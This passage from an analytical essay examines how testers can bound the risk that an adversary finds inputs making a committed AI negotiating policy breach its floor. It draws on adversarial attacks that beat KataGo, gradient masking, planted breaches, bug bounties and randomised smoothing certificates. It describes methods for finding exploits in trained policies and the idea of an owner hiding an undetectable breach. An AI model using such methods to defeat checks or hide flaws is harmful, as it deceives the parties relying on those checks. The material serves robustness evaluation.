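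A trained opponent can learn a plan for a whole negotiation, including early moves that only help later, but the testers must choose its reward carefully. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), adversaries trained only to lower their partner's reward in a coin-collecting game learned to collect no coins. Every partner then scored zero, so the test exposed no partner's weaknesses. The search found real weaknesses once the adversaries had to play in a way that would make sense with some possible partner. An opponent trained only to hurt A might similarly refuse every deal. Rewarding it with what B would earn, 70 for an accepted offer of 30 and nothing for a breakdown, gives it a reason to look for breaches.

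### Excellent Go programs that lose to weak play

The clearest results from trained opponents come from the board game Go. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it looks ahead through possible continuations, and researchers measure this look-ahead in "visits". At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against frozen copies of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The adversary started with random weights, played weaker versions of KataGo first and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

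The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without look-ahead, after training with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then gave KataGo a fixed rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the search against the repaired version of KataGo and found a different flaw. The new adversary led KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, where one move takes more than an hour on high-end home hardware. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until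 one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

The adversary is a poor player that loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from its games and beat a KataGo program even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting these flaws. Years of ordinary games had thus not revealed a weakness that a directed search could exploit almost every time.

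### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against such attacks. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had begun starting a small share of its practice games from positions with these rings. For the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that relies less on local patterns than KataGo's.

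The original adversary never beat the network defended with the practice positions. But an adversary trained further against that network won 92% of games, using 8% of the defence's computing power. Against the network from the nine rounds, one adversary won 90% of games using 26% of the defence's computing power, and another won 81% using 5%.

These percentages are based on all the training of the defended network. Training the network from the nine rounds took about 28,300 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), including 21,700 for the original KataGo network. The 81% adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, about a fifth of the roughly 6,600 used for the defence itself.

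The results also depended heavily on how far the defender looked ahead. The table gives the percentage of games the adversary won at the settings the two papers report.

| Defence | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 network | Original cyclic | – | 97 | – |
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" | 91 | – | – |
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | Retrained cyclic | – | 65 | 27 |
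| Practice positions, May 2024 network | Retrained cyclic | – | 75 | 56 |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | – | 59 | 42 |
| Nine rounds | "Atari" | 81 | 4 | – |
| Nine rounds | "Stall" | 91 | 5 | – |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | – | – | 78 |

All of these attacks were cyclic except the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating positions.

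The ninth-round adversary won 59% of games against the defended network at 4,096 visits of look-ahead, and still won 42% with 16 times as much. More look-ahead almost completely stopped the atari and stall adversaries, so a tester who had tried only those two might have concluded that the network was fairly safe at 4,096 visits. Their weak results reflected the limits of those two searches more than the strength of the network.

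Defending against known attacks was much easier than defending against new ones. After KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and from the cyclic adversary that had won 65% of games, their win rates fell to 0% at 512 visits and 3% at 4,096 visits. The researchers then trained an older cyclic adversary for another 293 GPU-days, and the resulting adversary won 75% of games against the improved network. An owner who reruns last year's successful attacks on this year's policy therefore learns mainly whether the repairs worked on those attacks.

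The fixed rule against early passing held up better, because it blocked that mistake whatever the opponent did. A's owner could similarly add ordinary code that rejects any number below 40. This works well if offers arrive as numbers in a form, but if B writes them in free text, some system must still interpret them, and B can look for wordings that the system misreads.

### Go since 2024

These experiments used networks from 2024 or earlier. KataGo's project log lists several stronger networks added since then, including a large one in April 2026, so the win rates may not apply to current versions.

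One later defence combines the two types of network. Ju, Wu and colleagues tested it in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), using 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. The estimated probability of a successful attack fell from 70% with a conventional network to 24% with the combined one. That is an improvement against known attacks, but the earlier defences had also done well against them before the researchers trained new adversaries.

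KataGo is still hard to beat with ordinary play. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026, but he had a two-stone head start and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. A month later, the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could beat the best Go programs by playing deliberately strange moves, even if the program had a nine-stone head start, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark fits the earlier experiments, but it is not a test of the current networks.

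### Why a search can miss an easy breach

A gradient search can fail because the gradients contain no useful information, a problem known as gradient masking. Suppose A's software rounds B's delay to whole hours before passing it to the network, and the policy accepts 30 after a delay of seven hours. A small change in the delay usually has no effect on the score, so a gradient search that starts at two hours never moves. Trying every whole number of hours up to 24 would find the breach.

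The choice of score can cause the same trouble. If the score is b, the probability of acceptance, and b is one in a billion, a change that considerably raises the odds barely changes b, and a computer may round the gradient to zero. Testers can often avoid this by using the logarithm of the odds, ln(b/(1 − b)), instead.

Gradient masking also undermines some measures meant to replace searches. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed a score called CLEVER, which estimates how far an input must move before a network's answer changes. If the network's current answer outscores every alternative by a margin m, and that margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, no move shorter than m/L can change the answer. CLEVER measures the margin's slope at many random points near the input and uses extreme-value theory to estimate L from the steepest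 slopes.

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that the estimate of L can be far too low if the network masks its gradients. With A's rounded delays, the slope is zero at almost every point, so the estimate of L is zero and the score is infinite, although a change of five hours is enough to cause a breach. Weng and colleagues later extended CLEVER to handle steps such as rounding, using a smooth substitute for the step when calculating the slopes. To use this extension, testers have to know that the step is there. One warning sign of masking is a gradient search that does worse than random candidates with the same budget, even though it has more information.

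Searches can also get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes the score worse although a larger change would lead to a breach. Suppose A's policy accepts a plain offer of 30 with probability 1%. Adding a deadline lowers this to 0.1%, and so does adding a draft contract, but adding both raises it to 95%. A search that starts from the plain offer, makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements will never find the combination. Restarting from different offers helps. If one starting point in 20 leads to the breach, 59 independent starts give a 95% chance of finding it.

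Tseng and colleagues saw signs of this problem in Go. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, their adversaries did poorly against KataGo at 16 visits or more, which could have been mistaken for a successful defence. The ninth-round adversary later beat the defended networks from all three rounds, even at 4,096 visits. The researchers suspect that the earlier adversaries had kept refining the first attack that partly worked. Progress can also come suddenly. The original cyclic adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days before it found a strategy that worked against deeper look-ahead, so a tester with less compute could have stopped just before then.

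Like a fuzzer, a search also misses any breach that lies outside the candidates it can generate. For example, testers who try only single messages will miss a breach that depends on an earlier concession. This problem is smaller in Go, because each turn offers only a limited set of legal moves, whereas B can write almost anything.

Human searchers also have limits. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, reproduced the gift attack when KataGo used a single visit per move. *Positional adversarial training*, a web page from the project, reports that several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed, although the trained adversary won 91% of its games at 512. Those players knew what the attack looked like but could not carry it out. A human red team that finds no breach in A's policy may likewise have had the right idea but lacked the precision to make it work.

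### Planting breaches to grade a search

Testers can estimate d by running the search on policies with known breaches. Software engineers use a similar method called error seeding. Suppose a colleague makes 20 copies of A's policy and trains each to accept 30 in one kind of situation. The searchers don't know which situations, and they give each copy the same budget they will give the real policy. If they find an unplanned breach in a copy, they should check whether the original policy has it too.

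If the search finds 17 of the 20 planted breaches, the estimate of d is 85%, but with so small a sample the 95% lower limit is only 66%. If a tester starts with even odds that the real policy has a breach, then searches it and finds nothing, the probability of a breach falls to 13% using the estimate, or 26% using the lower limit. Even a search that found all 20 could miss up to 14% of such breaches, at the same confidence. To show that it misses at most 5%, the search would have to find all of 59 planted breaches.

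The overall estimate of d, 85%, can hide a type of breach that the search usually misses. Suppose 12 of the 20 planted breaches depend on wording, four on earlier messages and four on B's delay, and the search finds all of the first two types but only one that depends on delay. For breaches that depend on delay, the estimate of d is then 25%, and a failed search lowers the probability of such a breach only from 50% to 43%. B controls the timing, so the testers need a search that finds more of these breaches before they rely on the 85%.

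Planted breaches may also be easier to find than natural ones. The people who plant them choose triggers they can think of, and the people who design the search probably think of similar ones. Training a copy until it reliably accepts 30 may make it more likely to accept similar offers, which can lead the search to the breach. A natural breach might have a b(s) of 10% and no similar offers that lead to it. The natural breaches that remain are also those that training and earlier tests failed to remove. Wang and colleagues make this point about Go, where a program that plays against itself will tend to have already corrected the weaknesses that are easy to find.

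The bias can reverse if the planted breaches are too narrow. A copy that accepts 30 only after one exact sentence may be harder to break than a policy with a broad natural flaw, like KataGo's trouble with rings of many shapes. Testers should plant breaches of varying difficulty and report the results for each level.

A better check uses natural breaches that someone has already found, for example in earlier versions of A's policy. Tseng and colleagues in effect ran such a check when they started an adversary from KataGo's own weights and trained it against the 2022 network, which they knew lost 97% of its games to the cyclic attack. After 50 million training steps, the adversary's win rate had not risen. If they had used only this method on a new program, they could have learned almost nothing from its failure to find an attack.

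None of these checks measures the chance of finding a breach that A's owner has hidden on purpose. An owner who knows how the testers search can run the same search before disclosing the policy, and keep only a breach that the search misses.

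## How much more can later adversaries search than the testers did?

Testers have to stop at some point so that someone can rely on the policy. An adversary with a copy can keep searching for as long as the commitment lasts, and needs to find only one usable breach.

Suppose the testers draw n offers from the test distribution, and B later draws m more from the same distribution. If the policy's breach rate is p, the chance that the testers see no breach and B then finds one is

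(1 − p)ⁿ × [1 − (1 − p)ᵐ]

Whatever p is, this probability is at most m/(n + m). To see why, imagine making all n + m draws in advance and dealing them out at random, n to the testers and m to B. If none shows a breach, B finds nothing. If at least one does, pick one that does. The testers' record can be clean only if that draw goes to B, which happens with probability m/(n + m).

With n = 10,000 tests and m = 1,000,000 later draws, the limit is 99%, which rules out very little. B's million draws would cost $10,000 at one cent each. A policy with a breach rate of 4.6 in a million comes close to the limit, with a 94.5% chance of passing all 10,000 tests and then breaching at least once in B's draws.

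Lowering the limit to 1% takes 99 tests for every later try. For a million later tries, that is 99 million tests, which would cost $990,000. The limit is a little cautious, since the exact maximum over all values of p falls below 1% at 37 tests per try. But m, the number of later tries, has to include those made by anyone who might pass on to B a wording that works.

The 1% is the chance, judged before testing starts, that the record will be clean and B will still find a breach. B's chance of success once the record has turned out clean is a different quantity, and it depends on a prior. With a uniform prior, the average of (1 − p)ᵐ after n clean tests is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so B finds a breach with probability

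m/(n + m + 1)

In the example this is again 99%. But a uniform prior gives no weight to the possibility that the policy never breaches. Suppose the testers start with even odds that it never does, and a uniform prior over p otherwise. B's chance after 10,000 clean tests is then 0.01%, because hardly any flawed policies would have passed under that prior. If the testers keep the even odds but spread the flawed policies' breach rates evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a billion to 1, B's chance is about 15%. Because the answer depends so much on the prior, two sides who don't share one may prefer the first limit, which doesn't require a prior.

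Testers who can't run 99 tests per try could instead use the extreme-value method of Jones and colleagues to forecast the results of B's larger random search.

### Better searches

B has no reason to draw offers at random. If B's search finds breaches M times as often as random draws do, its m tries will find about as many breaches as M × m random ones. In the humanoid experiment described earlier, a learned predictor found a fall in a median of 33 episodes, while random starting postures would have taken about 76,000. If B had the same advantage, testers who drew at random would need around 230,000 tests for each try B makes later.

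The testers can run guided searches too, and the argument about dealing out draws still works if each complete search counts as one draw. If the testers run n independent searches with a given program and budget, and B later runs m more with the same program and budget, the chance that all of the testers' searches fail and at least one of B's succeeds is at most m/(n + m). If each side runs one search, the limit is 50%. Lowering it to 1% takes 99 searches for each of B's, which is rarely practical. One of the Go adversaries took 1,401 GPU-days, and 99 searches of that size would use nearly five times the computing power spent on training the network it beat.

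Even then, the limit applies only to the program the testers ran. B may have a better one, and if the commitment lasts for years, B can use methods invented after the testers stopped.

### One attacker and a well-funded defender

The discussion so far has assumed that the testers found no breaches. If they do find some and the owner repairs them one at a time, even a testing budget much larger than the adversary's may not be enough to keep the adversary from finding another. The computer scientist Ross Anderson illustrates this in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) with a large program that has a million bugs, each with a mean time to failure of a billion hours. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer that runs the program, and he can do only 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of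 PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

Together, the million bugs cause a failure about once every 1,000 hours, so Paddy, who tests for 1,000 hours a year, finds one bug in his first year. Brian tests for 10 million hours and finds about 10,000 bugs, but there is only a 1% chance that Paddy's bug is among them. After ten years, that chance is only about 10%. Anderson says that Brian finds 100,000 bugs in a year and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's, but those figures would require 100 million hours of testing a year.

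This doesn't contradict the limit of m/(n + m), which would be 0.01% for someone who tests 10,000 times less than the defender, because that limit applies only to a clean record and Brian's record contains thousands of failures. All his repairs together lower the program's failure rate by only 1%. A's policy would be in the same position if its owner had found 10,000 wordings that got 30 accepted and trained the policy to reject each of them, while 990,000 others still worked.

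Anderson considers several things that might reduce the attacker's advantage. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, but Paddy would then need 100 volunteers to find one a year, which is still far less effort than Brian has to make. A single repair might also remove a whole class of bugs, as a new compiler could if half of them were of the same type. Or the designers could make the critical part of the system small enough to test thoroughly. The fixed rule against numbers below 40, mentioned earlier, would do something similar for A.

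### Does disclosure help both sides equally?

Anderson proved in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that openness helps attackers and defenders equally under standard assumptions. Under those assumptions, Paddy's success isn't a reason for A to keep its policy secret.

The proof starts from a model of how software improves with testing. After t random tests, with each bug repaired when it appears, the chance that the next test fails is about K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. Now suppose that hiding the code makes every bug λ times harder to find. An attacker needs λ times as many tries, but the testers had the same handicap, so their t tests removed only as many bugs as t/λ tests of open code would have. The two effects cancel:

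(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

Anderson assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, that the bugs are independent and identically distributed, that testers find them at random, and that each is fixed as soon as it is found. Ordinary software often departs from these assumptions. A study that Anderson cites found that IBM once fixed mainframe bugs, on average, only the eighth time customers reported them. Testers don't search at random either. After one person has tested a program until it seems very reliable, a second person may quickly find several bugs, and B would be a second person with hostile intentions.

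The assumption about repairs matters most for A, whose disclosed policy has to stay frozen because any change would make it a different policy from the one B examined. Without repairs, the breach rate stays at p however many tests anyone runs, instead of falling as K/t. Testing can still lead people to reject a bad policy before they rely on it, and a form of the symmetry still holds at that stage. If the testers have the same access as B will have, better access speeds up both searches and leaves m/(n + m) unchanged.

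The symmetry ends once the talks begin, because the policy is frozen and A's owner can no longer repair it. In ordinary software, a defender who finds a bug after release can fix it before most attackers discover it. If A's owner finds a wording that gets the policy to accept 30, the owner can only withdraw the commitment or hope that B doesn't notice. If B finds the wording first, B can use it repeatedly and share it. Disclosure can then make breaches λ times easier for B to find, with no repairs to offset this.

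Letting the owner make repairs would weaken the commitment in another way, because an owner who can replace the policy to fix a fault can also replace it to escape a promise. The two sides could agree on only repairs that add rejections. These can't weaken A's floor, but they could break a promise to accept 40.

### The rising cost of each new breach

Adversaries also face diminishing returns. Böhme and Falk (2020, *Fuzzing*) ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using over four years of processor time. The number of additional bugs grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of machines. If finding one more bug takes twice as many machines, finding two more takes four times as many, and finding three more takes eight times as many.

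The researchers estimated how quickly thousands of machines would search by dividing every recorded time from their test runs by the number of machines. This assumes that the machines share their discoveries instantly, so real searches would probably scale worse.

In Böhme and Falk's example, Google stops finding new bugs with 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million for a month and finds five critical ones. An attacker who wants to find five more would need 250 million machines. They put the chance that an attacker with 5 million machines finds even one at about 15% or less. That estimate seems too low, because finding five bugs with every hundredfold increase in machines implies finding an average of at least 0.75 bugs when the number of machines doubles, as it does here.

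The trouble for A is that B doesn't need five breaches. Anderson's model makes it possible to work out the chance of a single one. If the next test finds a new flaw with probability K/t, adding this up over B's m tries after the testers' n gives an average of

K ln(1 + m/n)

new flaws. This grows with the logarithm of the search, as Böhme and Falk observed. Five flaws for each hundredfold increase correspond to K = 1.09. If B searches 100 times as much as the testers did, it finds about five new flaws on average, and its chance of finding at least one is over 99%. If it searches exactly as much, the chance is 53%. To keep it near 1%, the testers again have to do about 100 times as much as B.

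Böhme and Falk point out that their exponential law fails if only one flaw remains or if all the flaws are equally rare. The chance of finding a given flaw then rises almost in proportion to the number of machines, until it reaches about 63%. If one wording in a billion is bad, for example, a search 100 times as large is nearly 100 times as likely to succeed, as long as the chance of success is still small. A security researcher they quote notes that better ways of generating inputs can also cut the resources needed by orders of magnitude.

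Repeating someone else's search takes little time with more machines. The researchers calculated that 512 machines would need less than a minute to find the bugs that one machine found in five hours and 40 minutes. If B had 512 times the testers' resources, it could repeat their whole search in a fraction of the time and spend the rest on new ideas.

### Searches get cheaper

An adversary can wait for prices to fall below what the testers paid. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years, which is 169-fold over two years. If the cost of searching for breaches fell as fast, an adversary with 1% of the testers' budget could run 1.69 times as many tries as the testers two years later, and the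 limit of m/(n + m) would be 63%.

This is a rough proxy. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect measure of what AI costs in the market. They also find that the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Running A's frozen policy is also a separate expense from running the AI that designs the search. The policy stays the same size, so the cost of each run depends more on the price of computing power. They find that this price has fallen at only a sixth of the exponential rate, or about 1.5-fold a year. Repeating random tests will therefore get cheaper much more slowly than thinking of clever offers will.

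Other measures show a smaller change. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) finds that the quality-adjusted posted prices of AI services fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used enough extra tokens to outweigh the lower price of each token. The table applies these rates to a tester and an adversary who spend the same amount two years apart.

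| Price that falls | Fall per year | Adversary's tries per test | Limit on a clean record followed by a breach | Testers' budget for a 1% limit, as a multiple of the adversary's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given benchmark score, average | 13-fold | 169 | 99.4% | 16,700 |
| Given benchmark score, two years after AI first reached it | 4.7-fold | 22 | 95.7% | 2,190 |
| AI services, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | 4.3 | 81% | 430 |
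| Computing power | 1.5-fold | 2.4 | 70% | 230 |
| Completed task | none | 1 | 50% | 99 |

Even if prices stay constant, adversaries as a group may be able to search more because there is more hardware to rent. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Giving adversaries less time and fewer tries

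A commitment that expires soon leaves less time to search and less time for prices to fall. Suppose B can run 1,000 tries a second. If B receives its copy an hour before the talks end, it can make 3.6 million tries, and keeping the limit at 1% takes about 356 million earlier tests, costing $3.6 million. If B has only ten seconds, 990,000 tests costing $9,900 are enough. But B also needs time to check that the floor is real, and it can use that time to look for a way around the floor. A neutral tester that both sides trust could do the checking beforehand.

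An owner who keeps a policy in use for longer could watch for signs that it should be retired. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest breach probability among the queries a system actually receives, and using it to forecast how much longer the system can run at low risk. This would give little warning if B searches on a private copy of the policy and sends only the offer that works.

The owner can cap the number of tries by keeping the policy on a neutral server. If B may submit only 100 offers and draws them at random, 9,900 clean tests keep the limit at 1%. The cap fails if B can open new accounts or buy other people's results, and it doesn't work at all once B has the weights.

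Private randomness can make a copy of the policy less useful to B. The owner could train 1,000 variants, disclose all of them, and have a neutral party pick one at random after B has sent its offer. A wording that gets 50 of the variants to accept 30 has a b(s) of 5%, which is below the earlier threshold of 9.1%. B would need a wording that works on at least 91 variants. That is much harder to find if the variants have different weaknesses, but variants that learned from the same data may well share most of them. The result of the draw has to stay secret only until B commits to its wording, but B must not get many new draws. If B loses almost nothing by returning, a wording with a 5% chance works within 14 attempts about half the time.

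### Paying people to look

The owner can try to show that finding a breach costs more than it is worth, instead of estimating how many tries B will make. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines the cost to break a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. A company can estimate this cost by offering a reward for reporting a vulnerability. If someone claims the reward, the cost to break was no higher than the amount paid. Schechter argues that if the company pays for every separate flaw, repairs each one and eventually gets no more reports, the cost to break is at least the reward. As a precedent, he cites the security company RSA, which offered up to $200,000 for breaking the keys of its encryption system.

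For A's frozen policy, a single valid claim ends the commitment, since nobody can repair the flaw. An unclaimed reward is more useful. Suppose each of the 100 units is worth $100, and A's owner offers $10,000 to anyone who gets the policy to accept 30 units. By getting it to accept 30 instead of making an honest offer of 40, B gains at most 10 units, or $1,000. If the reward goes unclaimed because finding a breach costs over $10,000, B does better not to look. Unlike a count of random tests, an unclaimed reward provides evidence about whatever methods the searchers used.

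However, an unclaimed reward shows little if nobody tried to earn it. Ozment (2004) points out in *Bug Auctions* that a company can't know how many people are actively testing its product. He adds that the unclaimed amount only approximates the cost to break, because it includes the searchers' risks and the trouble of making a claim, and that searchers could agree to hold back reports until the reward rises. He proposes registering searchers with a trusted third party, which would at least give B a rough count. The third party could also hold the money so that the owner can't refuse to pay.

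Searchers may also profit more from using what they find than from reporting it. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models reward programs whose participants are potential enemies of the company and may attack its system if the reward is too low. A wording that earns $1,000 in one deal with A earns $10,000 in ten, so the reward has to exceed what a finder could make from all the deals in which the wording would work. An owner who has hidden a breach behind a cryptographic key can safely offer any reward, because no outsider could feasibly find the breach.

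An unclaimed reward also loses value as evidence when searches get cheaper. If the cost of searching falls 13-fold a year, a search that costs $10,000 today will cost less than B's $1,000 gain after about 11 months, and about $59 after two years. If the cost only halves each year, the same search will cost $2,500 after two years. The owner would therefore have to keep the reward open for as long as the commitment lasts, and B would have to check that it was still unclaimed just before relying on the policy.

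## When can random tests guarantee behaviour in every situation?

More tests, better searches and larger rewards all leave some chance that B will find a situation nobody tried. Testers can rule that out only if they can infer from the result in one situation how the policy acts in others. That inference requires a suitable structure, either in the policy or in the way offers reach it.

### When a better offer never does worse

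Suppose A's policy is monotone in the size of the offer, meaning that raising A's share never lowers the chance of acceptance when everything else stays the same. The policy is then no more likely to accept 30 than 39. Any upper limit that tests place on the chance of accepting 39 therefore also applies to every lower offer with the same wording, timing and history.

If B can return with an offer of 40 at a delay cost of 1, even an offer of 0 is worth making once the probability of a breach exceeds 1/41, or 2.4%. If 122 runs with an offer of 39 produce no breach, they rule out a probability that high at 95% confidence, which is enough to deter every whole-number offer below 40. Testing those 40 offers separately, each against its own threshold, would take about 2,500 runs.

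The saving is smaller when an offer has many terms. Suppose A scores each term from 0 to 10 and promises to reject any package that totals less than 10. With two terms, there are 55 such packages, and testing the ten that total 9 covers the rest. With ten terms, there are 92,378, and testers would still have to try the 48,620 that total 9.

Some other problems need checks only at boundaries. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, study systems that change step by step, such as road networks. They look for a barrier certificate, a score that starts below a limit, is above it in every unsafe state and can never cross it as the system runs. If the system is monotone and every state above an unsafe one is also unsafe, they can verify the score with a finite number of checks at the edges of cells. Under mild conditions on the cells, the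 number of simulator queries grows only in proportion to the number of variables. The method certified an oscillator network with 13,659 variables.

Alavi and colleagues assume monotonicity, which they say often follows from physical laws. No such law applies to a trained network, which might reject 39 and 30 but accept 4.5 because it misreads the number as 45. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) distinguishes networks that are monotone by construction, such as those whose weights all have the same sign, from training methods that encourage monotonicity but don't guarantee it. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) warns that making a network monotone by construction significantly restricts what it can learn.

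More simply, A's owner could have the network read everything except the number and output the smallest share it will accept. A line of ordinary code would then accept any number at or above that share. One run would show how the policy treats every possible number in that context. But the same line of code could just as easily enforce the floor of 40, so monotonicity is more useful for commitments too complicated to write as a rule. Monotonicity also doesn't show how the policy behaves in other contexts, and B still chooses the context.

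### Letting chance choose part of the situation

The two sides can limit B's choice of context by having a neutral program choose part of it at random. As explained earlier, B's breach rate is at most M times the testers' rate, where M is the largest ratio between B's probability of producing a situation and theirs. Suppose B picks one of 50 standard reasons for offering 30, and the program draws the wording, delay and history. If the testers draw the reason uniformly at random and everything else as the program does, M is at most 50, even if there are a billion wordings. About 1,650 clean tests then put an upper limit of 9.1% on B's breach rate.

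The limit weakens if B can draw more than one draft. For example, if B sees up to ten drafts and sends the most promising one, no situation becomes more than ten times as likely as before, so M is at most 500 and the testers need about 16,500 clean tests.

This arrangement requires no assumption about the network, but both sides have to trust the draw. They could each submit a sealed random number and use the sum, so that neither controls the result. The program also has to cover everything that could matter. If it draws the wording but lets B choose when to send the offer, the timing alone may give B all the control it needs. B also cannot explain anything that the 50 standard reasons leave out, which could leave both sides much worse off.

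### Majority votes under noise

Randomised smoothing lets B choose how to change the input but makes small changes ineffective. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) replace a network's decision on an input with its majority decision on many noisy copies of that input. They make each copy by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input number.

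Suppose the network rejects a fraction q of the noisy copies of an offer, and B then moves the offer by a distance d. The noisy copies of the new offer overlap with those of the old one, so the network must still reject many of them. In the worst case, it accepts exactly the copies that lie furthest in the direction of B's move. They make up 1 − q of the original copies, so acceptance starts at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(q) from the original offer, where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. After the move, the network rejects a fraction

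Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − d/σ)

of the copies. This stays above one half, so the majority still rejects, as long as

d < σΦ⁻¹(q)

With σ = 0.5 and q = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. The result holds for any network, and Cohen and colleagues prove that a larger radius can't be guaranteed from q alone.

Suppose B can vary only its delay, measured in hours. If 299 noisy runs all end in rejection, we can be 95% confident that q is at least 99%. The smoothed policy then rejects the offer at every delay within 1.16 hours of the tested one. Eleven such tests, at delays 2.3 hours apart, cover every delay up to a day, including any that B may pick later.

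The policy described earlier, which rounds delays to whole hours and accepts 30 after seven, would fail the tests. Even in a test centred 1.16 hours from seven, it would accept 30 in about 9% of the noisy runs. If the policy accepted 30 only during one particular second, the tests would probably miss it, but the majority vote would overrule that acceptance anyway.

With grids of tests, testers had to know how quickly b(s) can change, but they couldn't measure it. Smoothing solves this problem because the noise limits how quickly the vote can change, to at most 0.4/σ per unit of distance. Smoothing doesn't reduce the number of tests needed to cover many features at once, which still grows exponentially with the number of features.

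The radius grows only slowly as the number of noisy runs increases. The table gives the radius for σ = 0.5 at 99.9% confidence when every run ends in rejection.

| Noisy runs | Lower limit on q | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9993% | 2.17 |

Ten times as many runs cut the largest possible share of acceptances to a tenth. But the tails of the normal distribution are so thin that the cutoff for this smaller share is only slightly further from the mean.

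More noise gives a larger radius but makes the network less accurate. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3. Their procedure gives no answer when the vote is too close, and they note that an adversary can cause this by moving the input to where the vote is nearly even.

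### What distance means for a worded offer

Gaussian noise suits a delay, but testers can't add half a unit of noise to the word "final". For text, researchers usually hide or delete words at random and count how many words an adversary changes. Suppose A's software deletes each word of a message with probability m before the network reads it, and takes a majority vote over many such copies. If B changes r words, all of them disappear from a copy with probability mʳ, and the network then can't tell the new message from the old one. The vote for rejection is therefore at least

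q − (1 − mʳ)

With q = 0.99 and m = 0.9, B can change any six words and the vote for rejection stays above 52%. With seven changes, the guarantee no longer holds. The drawback is that the network's input for a decision is only a tenth of the words.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) uses deletion in this way, which protects against inserted and deleted words as well as replaced ones. Longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be understood, so the method raises the deletion rate with length. This increased the typical number of texts that a certificate covers by up to 30 orders of magnitude.

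Although there are many of these texts, they may not be the ones that matter to A. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) separates edits that preserve meaning, such as synonyms, from edits that change it, such as a negation or a different quantity. Changing "30" to "60" is a single edit, so if A's policy rejects an offer of 30, a certificate for six changed words would require it to reject a generous offer of 60 too. B can also reword the whole message without changing its meaning, and the certificate would no longer cover it. A's owner would at least have to keep the number out of the text that the software deletes from. Rewriting offers into a standard form might help with the paraphrases.

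### Noise over many rounds

A negotiation has several rounds, and B can adapt each message to A's earlier replies. A separate certificate for each round doesn't settle how the talks as a whole will end. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore certify the final outcome. Their policy adds fresh Gaussian noise to what it observes at each step and acts on that single noisy observation, without a vote. If it succeeds with probability p when nobody interferes, it succeeds with probability at least

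Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

against an adversary whose changes have a total size of D, the square root of the sum of their squares. Kumar and colleagues prove this by showing that no adaptive adversary does better in the worst case than one who spends the entire allowance on the first step.

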